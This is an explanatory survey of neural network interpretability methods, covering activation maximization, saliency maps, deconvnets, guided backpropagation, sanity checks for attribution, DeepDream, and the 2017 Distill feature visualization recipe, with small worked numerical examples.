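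In a second test, Erhan and colleagues checked whether each pattern was specific to its neuron. They fed the pattern for neuron $i$ into the network, recorded the output of every neuron $j$ in the set, and displayed the results as a matrix. They rescaled each column so that neurons that respond to nearly everything wouldn't dominate. The diagonal stood out, so most patterns activated their own neuron much more than the others. This means the method hadn't just found a few images that excite neurons in general. The test left out real digits and photographs, so it doesn't show that the neurons respond only to these patterns. The result also doesn't hold for every network. Nguyen and colleagues note that in a later image classifier, an image made to activate the output for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike.

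A neat pattern in a neuron's optimal stimulus doesn't prove that the neuron has learned anything. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, a project page for a network design from 2010, extends Berkes and Wiskott's analysis to arbitrary networks. It approximates the activation around the optimal stimulus with a quadratic function, then finds the changes to the stimulus that reduce the activation least. For trained neurons, these changes were often recognizable, such as moving, rotating or resizing a striped pattern. Neurons with random weights could have striped optimal stimuli too, but the changes that reduced their activation least were usually unrecognizable.

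### Two other ways to picture a neuron

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximization with two alternatives. The first works only on networks that can generate images. They fixed one neuron of the deep belief network at 1, let the network generate images, and looked at the images and their average. For the digits, the average looked like one digit or two superimposed, while activation maximization tended to produce parts of images.

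Bayes' rule explains how the two can differ:

$$p(\text{on} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{on})\;p(\text{on})}{p(x)}$$

Sampling draws images from $p(x \mid \text{on})$, so it favours images that are common when the neuron is on. Activation maximization approximately seeks the image with the highest $p(\text{on} \mid x)$, however rare that image is. Suppose a neuron is on for 60 percent of whole 3s and 90 percent of isolated arcs, but 3s are ten times as common as arcs. If 3s make up 60 percent of the images that turn the neuron on, arcs make up only 9 percent. Sampling would then mostly produce 3s, while activation maximization would produce an arc. The arc arguably better shows what the neuron detects, but the 3s are a better guide to when it will be on. The two methods agree if nearly all the images that turn a neuron on are the same.

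The other alternative came from Lee and colleagues, who in 2008 had pictured a second-layer neuron by adding up the first-layer filters to which it connects most strongly, each multiplied by its connecting weight. This is quick, but someone has to choose how many filters to include (Erhan and colleagues settled on 100 by eye), and the sum ignores the squashing functions between the layers. The gradient used in activation maximization takes account of them. If $s_k$ is the output of first-layer neuron $k$, $w_k$ its filter and $v_k$ the weight from it to the second-layer neuron, the gradient is

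$$\sum_k v_k\, s_k(1 - s_k)\, w_k$$

When every $s_k$ is near 0.5, each factor $s_k(1-s_k)$ is about 0.25 and the gradient points the same way as Lee's sum. But if a neuron's output is 0.99, its factor is 0.0099 and its filter adds almost nothing to the gradient. Lee's picture is therefore roughly a single step of gradient ascent from a point where no first-layer neuron's output is close to 0 or 1.

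In the experiments, the sum of filters seemed to capture only parts of what activation maximization found, and activation maximization produced sharper patterns. Erhan and colleagues admitted that they compared the results by eye, without an objective measure, and sharper patterns aren't necessarily more accurate. The three methods did find related patterns for many neurons. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if the methods were less similar mathematically.

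### The failure on larger patches

When Erhan and colleagues tried natural image patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer led to a single optimum. Sampling also failed, because the images generated for one neuron fell into many different groups and their average was meaningless. The researchers suggested that the methods had worked before because digits and tiny patches are simple data. They thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a neuron deep in the network when the images were larger.

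The explanation is plausible. The number of pixels can't be the whole cause, because a 20 by 20 patch has 400 pixels and the digits, which gave no trouble, have 784. But the larger patches also needed a newly trained network, and the report has no results that separate the effect of the data from that of the network.

Erhan and colleagues proposed three ways to handle several optima: average them, keep the strongest, or show them all. Averaging is risky because it can produce an input that barely activates the neuron. For the neuron that outputs $x_1^2 + x_2$, the two best inputs of norm 5 each give a response of about 25, but their average, (0, 0.5), gives only 0.5. Keeping the strongest hides the others, so only showing them all lets the viewer see that the neuron has more than one preferred input.

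Erhan and colleagues hoped that convolutional networks would make activation maximization work on large images again. They were half right. Nguyen and colleagues show that plain gradient ascent on a convolutional classifier of ordinary photographs readily produces an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper, but that looks like noise to a person. Researchers later added regularizers to steer the search towards images that people can interpret.

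### Maximizing the response of a brain

At the end of their report, Erhan and colleagues proposed comparing neurons in a network's deep layers with the features that scientists believe the higher visual cortex encodes. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) approached the comparison starting from the cortex, by applying activation maximization to a model of it.

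Shinkle and Lescroart used fMRI recordings of six people watching film clips. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called *voxels*. They ran the same clips through Inception V3, a network trained to classify photographs, and collected about 78,000 activation values per frame from 21 of its layers. They then fitted a weighted sum of these values to predict each voxel's response. The weights act as one more layer on top of Inception V3, so activation maximization can target a voxel's predicted response instead of a neuron's activation. Each search took 2,500 steps and used later refinements that suppress noise.

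They also changed the objective. Much of the visual cortex responds to some of the same things, so an image that maximized one voxel's predicted response might mainly show those. To make the search favour whatever set the target apart, they standardized the weights and subtracted the average over all cortical voxels, or over five chosen regions when the target was a whole region.

The images for single voxels matched what neuroscientists already knew. Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, showed patches of high contrast in the expected part of the visual field. Images for voxels in face regions showed eyes and mouths, and those for voxels in a scene region showed parts of buildings and streets. These matches are encouraging, but people easily see faces in vague shapes, and Shinkle and Lescroart acknowledge that they judged the images' contents only qualitatively.

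The stronger evidence comes from showing the images to people in a scanner. A program can compute exactly how strongly an image activates an artificial neuron, but an image made for a voxel only maximizes a predicted response, which may be wrong. In each of two subjects, four of the five target regions responded more to the images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one subject, but only in the face region for the other. Images based on the average of four people's predicted responses also produced significant differences in three regions in a separate group of four. The method can influence activity in some regions, though the groups were small and the results uneven.

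Shinkle and Lescroart claim to be the first to apply activation maximization to human fMRI responses through a model that draws on a whole network. The claim is narrow because Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, had already found that images predicted to produce maximal responses in people produced higher responses than images with average predictions. Synthetic images based on a model of the individual viewer also produced higher responses than those based on a model of a group or of another person.

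Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, compared network and cortex more directly. They started with 16 images that strongly activated channels of an older Inception network, then altered them until each layer had its own pattern of which images were similar. With natural images, these patterns are nearly the same in neighbouring layers, so a brain region that matches one layer tends to match several. When 30 people viewed the synthetic images, most layers matched limited areas of cortex, and these areas overlapped less than they did with natural images.

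Every feature in Shinkle and Lescroart's model comes from a network trained to classify photographs, so the images may partly reflect that training. Khosla and Wehbe (2026) avoided this in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* by training networks from scratch to predict fMRI responses in four higher visual regions. They examined the trained networks with feature visualization and by checking which labelled objects activated each modelled voxel. The face-region model still picked out heads, and the word-region model picked out signboards. But the models mostly kept their preferences even when trained without any images of the preferred category. A voxel whose maximizing image is full of eyes and mouths may therefore be responding to more general patterns that faces happen to contain.

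## Class images and saliency maps, two methods in one 2013 paper

Activation maximization shows what makes a neuron respond in general, but a developer looking at a misclassified photograph usually wants to know which parts of that photograph led to the result. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the same gradient for both purposes. Their first method, which is feature visualization, makes an image that represents a whole class. Their second marks the pixels in a given photograph that most affect the class score. Researchers now call this second method *attribution*, and the image it usually produces a *saliency map*.

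Simonyan and colleagues used one convolutional network, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from the 2013 ImageNet competition. It had five convolutional layers and three densely connected ones, the last of which outputs a score for each class. Its top guess was wrong for 39.7 percent of the validation images, and its top five guesses all missed the right class for 17.7 percent. Each output neuron corresponds to a named class, so one can choose a class and generate an image of it. The networks in the 2009 experiments had learned without labels, so nobody knew in advance what their neurons stood for.

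### An image for a class

With $S_c(I)$ as the score of class $c$ for an image $I$, the first method looks for

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

The second term is an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The search is gradient ascent, as in 2009, but it starts from an image of zeros instead of random pixels. The network was trained on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so an image of zeros represents the average photograph. Each step changes the image slightly to raise the score minus the penalty. After the last step, the researchers added the average image back for display.

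The penalty replaces the fixed norm and only discourages intense pixels. For the score $3x_1 + 4x_2$, the best input is (3, 4) divided by $2\lambda$. This is (3, 4) when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and (0.6, 0.8) when $\lambda$ is 2.5, which is the same pattern at a fifth of the intensity.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized a class's raw score rather than the probability the network computes from it, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 percent. Raising its score to 3 increases this to 88 percent, but so does lowering the other score to 0, which doesn't make the image look more like the first class. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the images were less distinct.

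The published images combine several aspects of a class in one picture. The paper presents them for readers to judge by eye and includes no measure of how well they represent what the network learned.

### A map for a photograph

If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network's score is far more complicated, but close to a given photograph $I_0$ it behaves approximately like a weighted sum:

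$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T}I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The second method therefore runs the photograph through the network and computes the gradient $w$ once, without changing the photograph. Each pixel has three gradient values, one per colour, and the map displays the largest absolute value. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would affect the score strongly, but the map doesn't show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the score. For the published maps, the researchers averaged the results over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

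A network that takes two pixels and outputs the score $x_1x_2$ shows how much the two methods can differ. For the photograph (1, 3), the score is 3 and the gradient is (3, 1). Raising the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, while raising the second by 0.1 adds only 0.1, so the first pixel matters more even though it is darker. For the photograph (3, 1), the second pixel matters more.

Among all inputs of norm 1, the score is highest when the two values are equal, at about 0.71 each, or −0.71 each. Both give a score of 0.5, while the photograph (1, 3) scaled down to norm 1 gives only 0.3. Neither pixel matters more than the other in this image. (The example fixes the norm because the penalty doesn't settle on an image here. With $\lambda$ below 0.5 the best input grows without limit, and above 0.5 it shrinks to zero.)

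A saliency map and a class image can differ because the map describes the class score near a particular input, while the class image describes where the score is highest. They agree for a linear score such as $3x_1 + 4x_2$, whose highest-scoring inputs of a given norm are proportional to its gradient. Deep networks are not linear, so neither method can replace the other.

### From maps to boxes

Simonyan and colleagues also used their saliency maps to enter the competition's localization task, in which a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. They took the top 5 percent of pixels in a map as samples of the object and the bottom 30 percent as samples of the background. A standard segmentation program used these samples to separate the object from the background by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object.

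The task allows five guesses per image, and 46.4 percent of the test images had no guess with both the right class and a well-placed box. The winning entry had an error of 29.9 percent, but it was trained on boxes that people had drawn, while this network was trained only on class labels. The group's entry from the year before, which used boxes, had an error of 50 percent.

So the maps contain information about where objects are. It is hard to say how much, because the colour segmentation also contributed to the result and the paper reports no result for the maps alone. An accurate bounding box is also poor evidence that a map explains the network. If a network recognized boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and locate the boat badly.

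### Projecting activations back to pixels

Simonyan and colleagues were partly responding to another new method, the *deconvolutional network* or deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It starts from a real photograph and one activation that the photograph produces. The program sets all other activations in that layer to zero and works back towards the pixels, approximately reversing three operations in each layer:

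1. *Pooling* keeps only the largest activation in each small region. The program has recorded where each one was, and it puts the value back there.
2. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the program does the same to the values on their way down.
3. The filters combined values from the layer below, and the program applies flipped copies of them to spread the values out again.

The result resembles a small piece of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations in the validation images, next to the original patches. One set of patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass in the background of each.

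They also used the projections to improve a network. The second-layer projections of a well-known classifier contained artifacts, which they traced to first-layer filters that moved across the image four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filter size from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and the new network classified better.

The researchers checked the projections by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording what changed. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the part that a projection had highlighted. In a picture of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the top guess from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". In another photograph, however, the strongest feature responded to human faces while the classifier's output depended on the dog, so the activation that a projection explains may have little to do with the final prediction.

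Simonyan and colleagues showed that a deconvnet computes almost the same thing as a gradient. The difference is at ReLU. A gradient passes through only if the neuron's input was positive on the way up, whereas a deconvnet passes a value only if the value itself is positive on the way down. A year later, *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced *guided backpropagation*, which requires both:

| Input on the way up | Value on the way down | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
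|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces sharp, attractive pictures, but it no longer computes the gradient of anything in particular.

### An older meaning of "feature visualization"

Zeiler and Fergus presented their projections under the heading "Feature Visualization". The name fit because they wanted to show what the features inside a network respond to, and real photographs were only their starting point. Others used similar language. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) grouped deconvnets with the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that did most to establish the term's current meaning, mentions in a note that attribution had also been called feature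 visualization.

In today's terms, the deconvnet pictures combine feature visualization and attribution. Searching the validation images for the nine strongest activations is feature visualization by dataset examples, and projecting each activation back to the pixels is attribution. In papers from before about 2017, "visualization" can mean either, so readers need to check which one is meant.

### Class activation mapping

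Another family of methods stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. In 2015 Zhou and colleagues introduced *class activation mapping*, for networks that average each channel over the image and compute the class scores as weighted sums of these averages. Applying the same weights before averaging shows how much each position contributes to a class score.

The five-pixel network from the beginning of this subject works almost like this, but with sums instead of averages. Its rising channel has activations 0, 0.8, 0, 0 and a weight of 2, and its falling channel has activations 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and a weight of −1. The weighted channels add up to the map −0.1, 1.6, −0.1, −0.1, whose values sum to the output of 1.3. The only positive value, 1.6, comes from the step from dark to bright.

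*Grad-CAM* extends this to other networks by weighting each channel by the average gradient of the score over that channel. It then sets negative totals to zero, which here would give 0, 1.6, 0, 0. The maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the photograph has pixels.

### Maps from networks with random weights

Saliency maps often trace the outline of the object, which can make them persuasive, but an edge detector does the same without any network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of an ImageNet classifier with random numbers in 17 stages, working down from the output, and recomputed the maps after each stage. A map that stays the same can't help anyone debug the network. They also ran the test on smaller networks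 that classify digits and clothing.

A second test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to classes, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's maps by those from guided backpropagation.

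The result was less clear for methods that multiply the gradient by the input. One is *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient over inputs between a blank image and the photograph, then multiplies it by the difference between the two. For a white digit on a black background, the product is zero at every black pixel whatever the weights are, so the shape of the digit survives. These maps changed little to the eye. But their signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and a rank correlation that included the signs fell to zero, so whether these methods pass the test depends on whether the user looks at the signs.

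### What the critics of the test found

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the similarity between maps from trained and random networks to the test images. A digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map would highlight it, and a map from a random network might too. Similar maps could then not be used to judge the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps from the two networks should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

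This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but the evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye. For an ordinary photograph of a single object, the maps of a trained and a random network may still look alike.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined why two tests disagreed. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient under randomization, but much better at predicting how blurring parts of an image would affect the output. They offered two explanations. First, the usual similarity measure gives its lowest values to maps that are unrelated noise, so a method that outputs random numbers would score very well. Plain gradients benefit from this because they are noisy. Second, randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If these layers don't respond to the smooth surface of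 a lake, no layer above can, so an accurate map has to leave the lake blank both before and after randomization.

The first point is a strong reason not to rank methods by this test. The second explains why a good map might change only partly while the lower layers are still trained, but guided backpropagation maps also stayed the same when no trained layer was left. The test can still be used to reject methods, though less conclusively, since a failure still needs an explanation.

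Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the model parameter randomisation test with two new versions. One averages maps over several noisy copies of the input to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps.

### Attribution evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the randomization test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticized. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps from before and after the last three layers were randomized had a rank correlation of about 1.00, but scored only about 0.45 to 0.56 on the criticized measure, so the choice of measure can determine the outcome. *GeoXplain* (2026), a visual tool for explaining weather models, treats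 passing the test as necessary, but not as proof that a map is scientifically valid.

The main alternative is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how fast the network's confidence falls. This has its own problem, because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. Painting patches black hid almost all of Grad-CAM's advantage over removing patches in random order. With black patches, the area under the confidence curve (lower is better) was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for random order. Cutting the patches out of the network's computation instead gave 0.336 and 0.512.

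Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. Their table supports this only weakly, because the same two methods lead under all four ways of removing patches and the differences between those two are within the margins of error. The classifier was also right on only 57 percent of the scans.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) found clearer reversals in a larger comparison of 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including several vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Class activation methods scored best on most networks when tested on whether the map fell inside a box around the object, but scoring against exact outlines of the objects showed that this was mostly because the box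 test was easy. This is another reason to be cautious about the boxes in the 2013 paper.

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect tests. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that attribution methods conflict because they compute different things, and the score $x_1x_2$ bears this out. For the photograph (1, 3), four common methods give:

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
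|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Drop in score when the pixel becomes 0 | 3 | 3 |

All four are correct. The gradient shows the effect of a small change, the last row shows the effect of removing a pixel, and integrated gradients divide the score of 3 between the pixels. Asking which pixel is "important" doesn't specify which of these to measure.

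Researchers now use the same methods to score features inside networks, where they can check the scores by changing a feature and measuring the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports this check for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. Scores from integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, correlated with the size of the effects at only about 0.26 to 0.28 and did not reliably predict their direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

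## The 2017 Distill method and the search for readable images

Simonyan and colleagues made their class images by gradient ascent with a penalty on intense pixels. Without any constraint, the same search on a convolutional network usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. In 2015 and 2016 researchers found several ways to steer the search towards readable images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined some of them in *Feature Visualization*, their 2017 article for the online journal Distill, and their method became the usual baseline for later work. It works badly on many newer networks, and researchers have been proposing replacements since 2023.

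### Where the noise comes from

Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the noise, but they think an important part of it comes from layers that skip positions, either by moving a filter several pixels at a time or by pooling. For example, a filter that adds up three neighbouring pixels and moves two pixels at a time along a strip of seven covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 count twice and the others once. The gradient of the total is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). Every step of gradient ascent therefore brightens pixels 3 and 5 more than their neighbours, even though the filter weights its three pixels equally. In a two-dimensional image the same effect produces checkerboards, and a deep network has several such layers.

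The number of pixels makes things worse. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a score were a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, changing each number by 0.01 in the right direction would raise the score by about 15. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, few people would notice the change. Deep networks aren't simple sums, but in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found a similar weakness in them. A network classified a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after a very slight alteration. Researchers call such images *adversarial examples*.

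Gradient ascent can easily produce them too if it starts from a photograph instead of random pixels, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used activation maximization both to visualize neurons and to make networks mistake a ladybird for a monarch butterfly. To cause the mistake, they changed each pixel by at most 1 percent of the brightness range for a convolutional network and 5 percent for a vision transformer. They suggest that the transformer may be more robust, but show examples from only three photographs and give no success rates.

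The neurons do respond to the noise, so it is a real finding about the network, but it doesn't help explain what a neuron detects in photographs.

### Penalties and random shifts

The most direct remedy is to penalize fine detail. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced *total variation* for this purpose, which in its simplest form is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The strip (0, 1, 0, 1) has a total variation of 3, and the strip (0, 0, 1, 1) has 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for the first strip and 3.5 for the second. Plain activation maximization would select the first. Subtracting 0.5 times the total variation changes the scores to 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0, so the smoother second strip is selected instead.

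The result depends on the weight of the penalty. At weights below 0.25, the striped pattern would still score highest. An even grey strip has no variation, so if its activation were 2.8, it would score higher than both of the others at any weight above 0.7. The penalty also lowers the score for real detail as well as noise, which is a problem if the neuron detects narrow stripes.

Also in 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune instead blurred the image slightly at each step. If every pixel in a row becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, a long alternation of 0 and 1 becomes an even 0.5 in one step, while the edge in (0, 0, 1, 1) only softens, to (0, 0.25, 0.75, 1). Repeated blurring still removes edges, so in 2016 Tyka used a bilateral filter, which mostly averages pixels of similar brightness and so preserves strong edges. Øygard had blurred the gradient rather than the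 image. This makes fine detail build up more slowly, but it can still appear if the gradient keeps pointing towards it.

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, introduced a different remedy, shifting the image at random by a few pixels before each step. A neuron with weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) has an activation of 2 for the strip (0, 1, 0, 1). A shift of one pixel in either direction gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and an activation of −2, so the average over the three positions is −0.67. A neuron with weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) also has an activation of 2 for its best strip, (0, 0, 1, 1), but a one-pixel shift only reduces this to 1, so the average is 1.33. Random shifts therefore favour coarse patterns without an explicit penalty on detail.

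### DeepDream

The same blog post made activation maximization famous outside research. The name people used for it came from *DeepDream* (2015), a follow-up with example code that the three engineers published two weeks later. DeepDream usually starts from a photograph and increases the activations of a whole layer. It maximizes the sum of their squares, so each neuron's own gradient is multiplied by twice its activation. A neuron with an activation of 3 therefore contributes three times as much to the gradient as an otherwise similar neuron with an activation of 1. If part of a cloud slightly activates some neurons for dog faces, the search makes that part more dog-like, which activates the same neurons more, until dogs appear in the sky.

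Mordvintsev and colleagues presented the technique as a way to find out what each layer had learned, and noted that it had also "generated some beautiful art". Web services and phone apps soon let people transform their own photographs. These pictures are harder to interpret as evidence about a network than pictures of single neurons, because many neurons contribute to each picture and the starting photograph strongly affects which of them dominate.

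### Learned generators

Penalties and shifts act on small neighbourhoods of pixels, so they have little effect on the overall structure of the image. An image made for the class "bell pepper" tends to have pieces of pepper scattered all over it. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network has learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local clues such as shiny green skin.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, obtained far more coherent images with the help of a second network, a *generator*. They trained it to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search then changes the code $h$ instead of the pixels:

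$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\; a(G(h)) - R(h)$$

Here $G(h)$ is the generator's image, $a$ is the activation of the chosen neuron, and $R$ is a mild penalty on extreme codes. The classifier in these experiments takes images with 154,587 pixel values. Changing one number in the code alters many of these values together and keeps the image plausible, whereas changing a pixel value directly affects only a single dot.

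The images for any one neuron resembled each other. A later version from the same group also learned which codes were realistic and added a little noise at every step, which made the results more varied.

These pictures look much more natural, but they don't show whether the classifier responds to a whole bell pepper or only to its skin. The generator has learned from photographs what whole objects look like, so it may draw a complete pepper in either case.

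Olah and colleagues place all of these methods on a scale from the unrestrained search, which finds noise, to a search through real photographs. The methods in between add some assumption about what images look like, known as a *prior*. A stronger prior makes the result look more natural, but it also makes it harder to tell what came from the network and what came from the prior.

### The Distill recipe

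For their own images, Olah and colleagues did without a learned generator. They worked with GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and visualized every channel in it. The method starts with a choice of objective:

| Target | What the search increases | What the image is for |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position | A feature at a fixed place |
| Channel | One channel's activations at all positions | A feature wherever it occurs |
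| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer | The layer as a whole, as in DeepDream |
| Class | The class's score or probability | One of the network's output categories |

Most of the article's images use the channel objective, which is why many of them show a repeating pattern. In the earlier five-pixel network, the strip (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) has one step from dark to bright, and the activations of the rising channel add up to 1. The strip (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) has two such steps and a total of 2. Each additional copy of the pattern raises the objective, so repetition in the image doesn't mean that the channel detects repetition.

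To visualize classes, the researchers preferred optimizing scores to optimizing probabilities, as Simonyan and colleagues had. They noted that the usual explanation for why scores work better may be wrong, and that probabilities may just be harder to optimize.

Their main technical contribution was to search in a different set of coordinates. A *Fourier transform* describes an image as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In photographs most of the energy is in the coarse waves. The method therefore describes the image by a list of numbers $z$, one for each wave, and multiplies each by a scale $w$ that is large for coarse waves and small for fine ones. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to a wave's strength in the image and $\eta$ is the step size, one step of plain gradient ascent changes that strength by

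$$\Delta x = w\,\Delta z = w\,(\eta\, w\, g) = \eta\, w^{2} g$$

If a coarse wave has a scale of 1, a fine wave has a scale of 0.1, and their gradients are equal, the coarse wave grows 100 times as fast. The published recipe uses Adam, an optimizer that evens out step sizes across the numbers it adjusts, so the ratio would be closer to 10. The program also searches over three independently varying mixtures of red, green and blue, because those colours tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

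The change of coordinates doesn't alter the best possible image, only the path the search takes. The researchers couldn't tell whether it merely speeds up the search or also leads to different images. Without the change, the search was still improving after very many steps, which suggests it was just slow. But the new coordinates still reduced the noise when every other restraint was turned off.

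The full recipe takes 2,560 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Before each step, the program transforms the image as follows:

1. Pad it by 16 pixels on each side.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random angle of up to 5 degrees in either direction.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

### Several images of one neuron

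A single optimized image can mislead even if it is free of noise, because a neuron may respond strongly to other things as well. Olah and colleagues therefore optimize several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image $a$, they compute a table $G_a$ that records how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions. They then add this *diversity term* to the objective:

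$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two tables, each written out as a vector. Suppose a layer has two channels, and one image activates only the first, with a value of 2 at one position. Its table has a 4 for the first channel paired with itself and zeros elsewhere. An image with the same activation at a different position has the same table, so the similarity is still 1. An image that activates only the second channel has a similarity of 0 with the first image. The term therefore rewards changes in texture or content but not in location.

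One example in "Feature Visualization" is unit 143 of mixed4a, a neuron in a middle layer that seems to detect the texture of fur. Its single optimized image had eyes and downward curves, which could suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves. The photographs that most strongly activated the neuron broadly supported the fur interpretation, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

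In a higher layer, diverse images showed that one neuron responds to several kinds of ball, which look different but still form one concept. No single label fits unit 55 of mixed4e, whose images showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers now call such neurons *polysemantic*. Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

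An alternative to visualizing a single neuron is to visualize a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. For instance, adding a black-and-white neuron to a mosaic neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. But choosing directions is hard. Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions about as meaningful as single neurons, while a 2017 study by Bau, Zhou and others found single neurons interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues report that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than neurons do. They chose the random directions they show because they could interpret them.

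The diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. A car that appeared only in an optimized image might be one of these artifacts, so it matters that the article also shows photographs for the same neuron.

### Their case for optimized images

Real photographs were needed to check the dog-fur neuron, but Olah and colleagues argue that optimization is still useful because it separates what causes an activation from what merely tends to accompany the cause. If a neuron responds to photographs of birds on branches, for example, a search that starts from noise should add a branch only if the branch raises the activation.

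Optimization is also more flexible because it doesn't depend on which photographs are in a dataset. A researcher can use it to see how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron too, or to track how a feature changes during training.

The first argument is good, but it gets weaker as the prior gets stronger, because a generator that has learned from photographs may add the branch anyway. A search for the strongest response also doesn't show what produces moderate ones. Dataset examples can cover the whole range of activations, which the researchers acknowledge is a big advantage. In the dog-fur case, the optimized images suggested an explanation, and photographs were used to test it.

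### Fixing the strength of the waves

The 2017 method often fails on deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) investigates why, using ten images generated for each of 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more energy in the fine waves than photographs do, unlike images from older networks such as VGG. The 2017 method favors coarse waves early in the optimization, but this only delays the fine ones.

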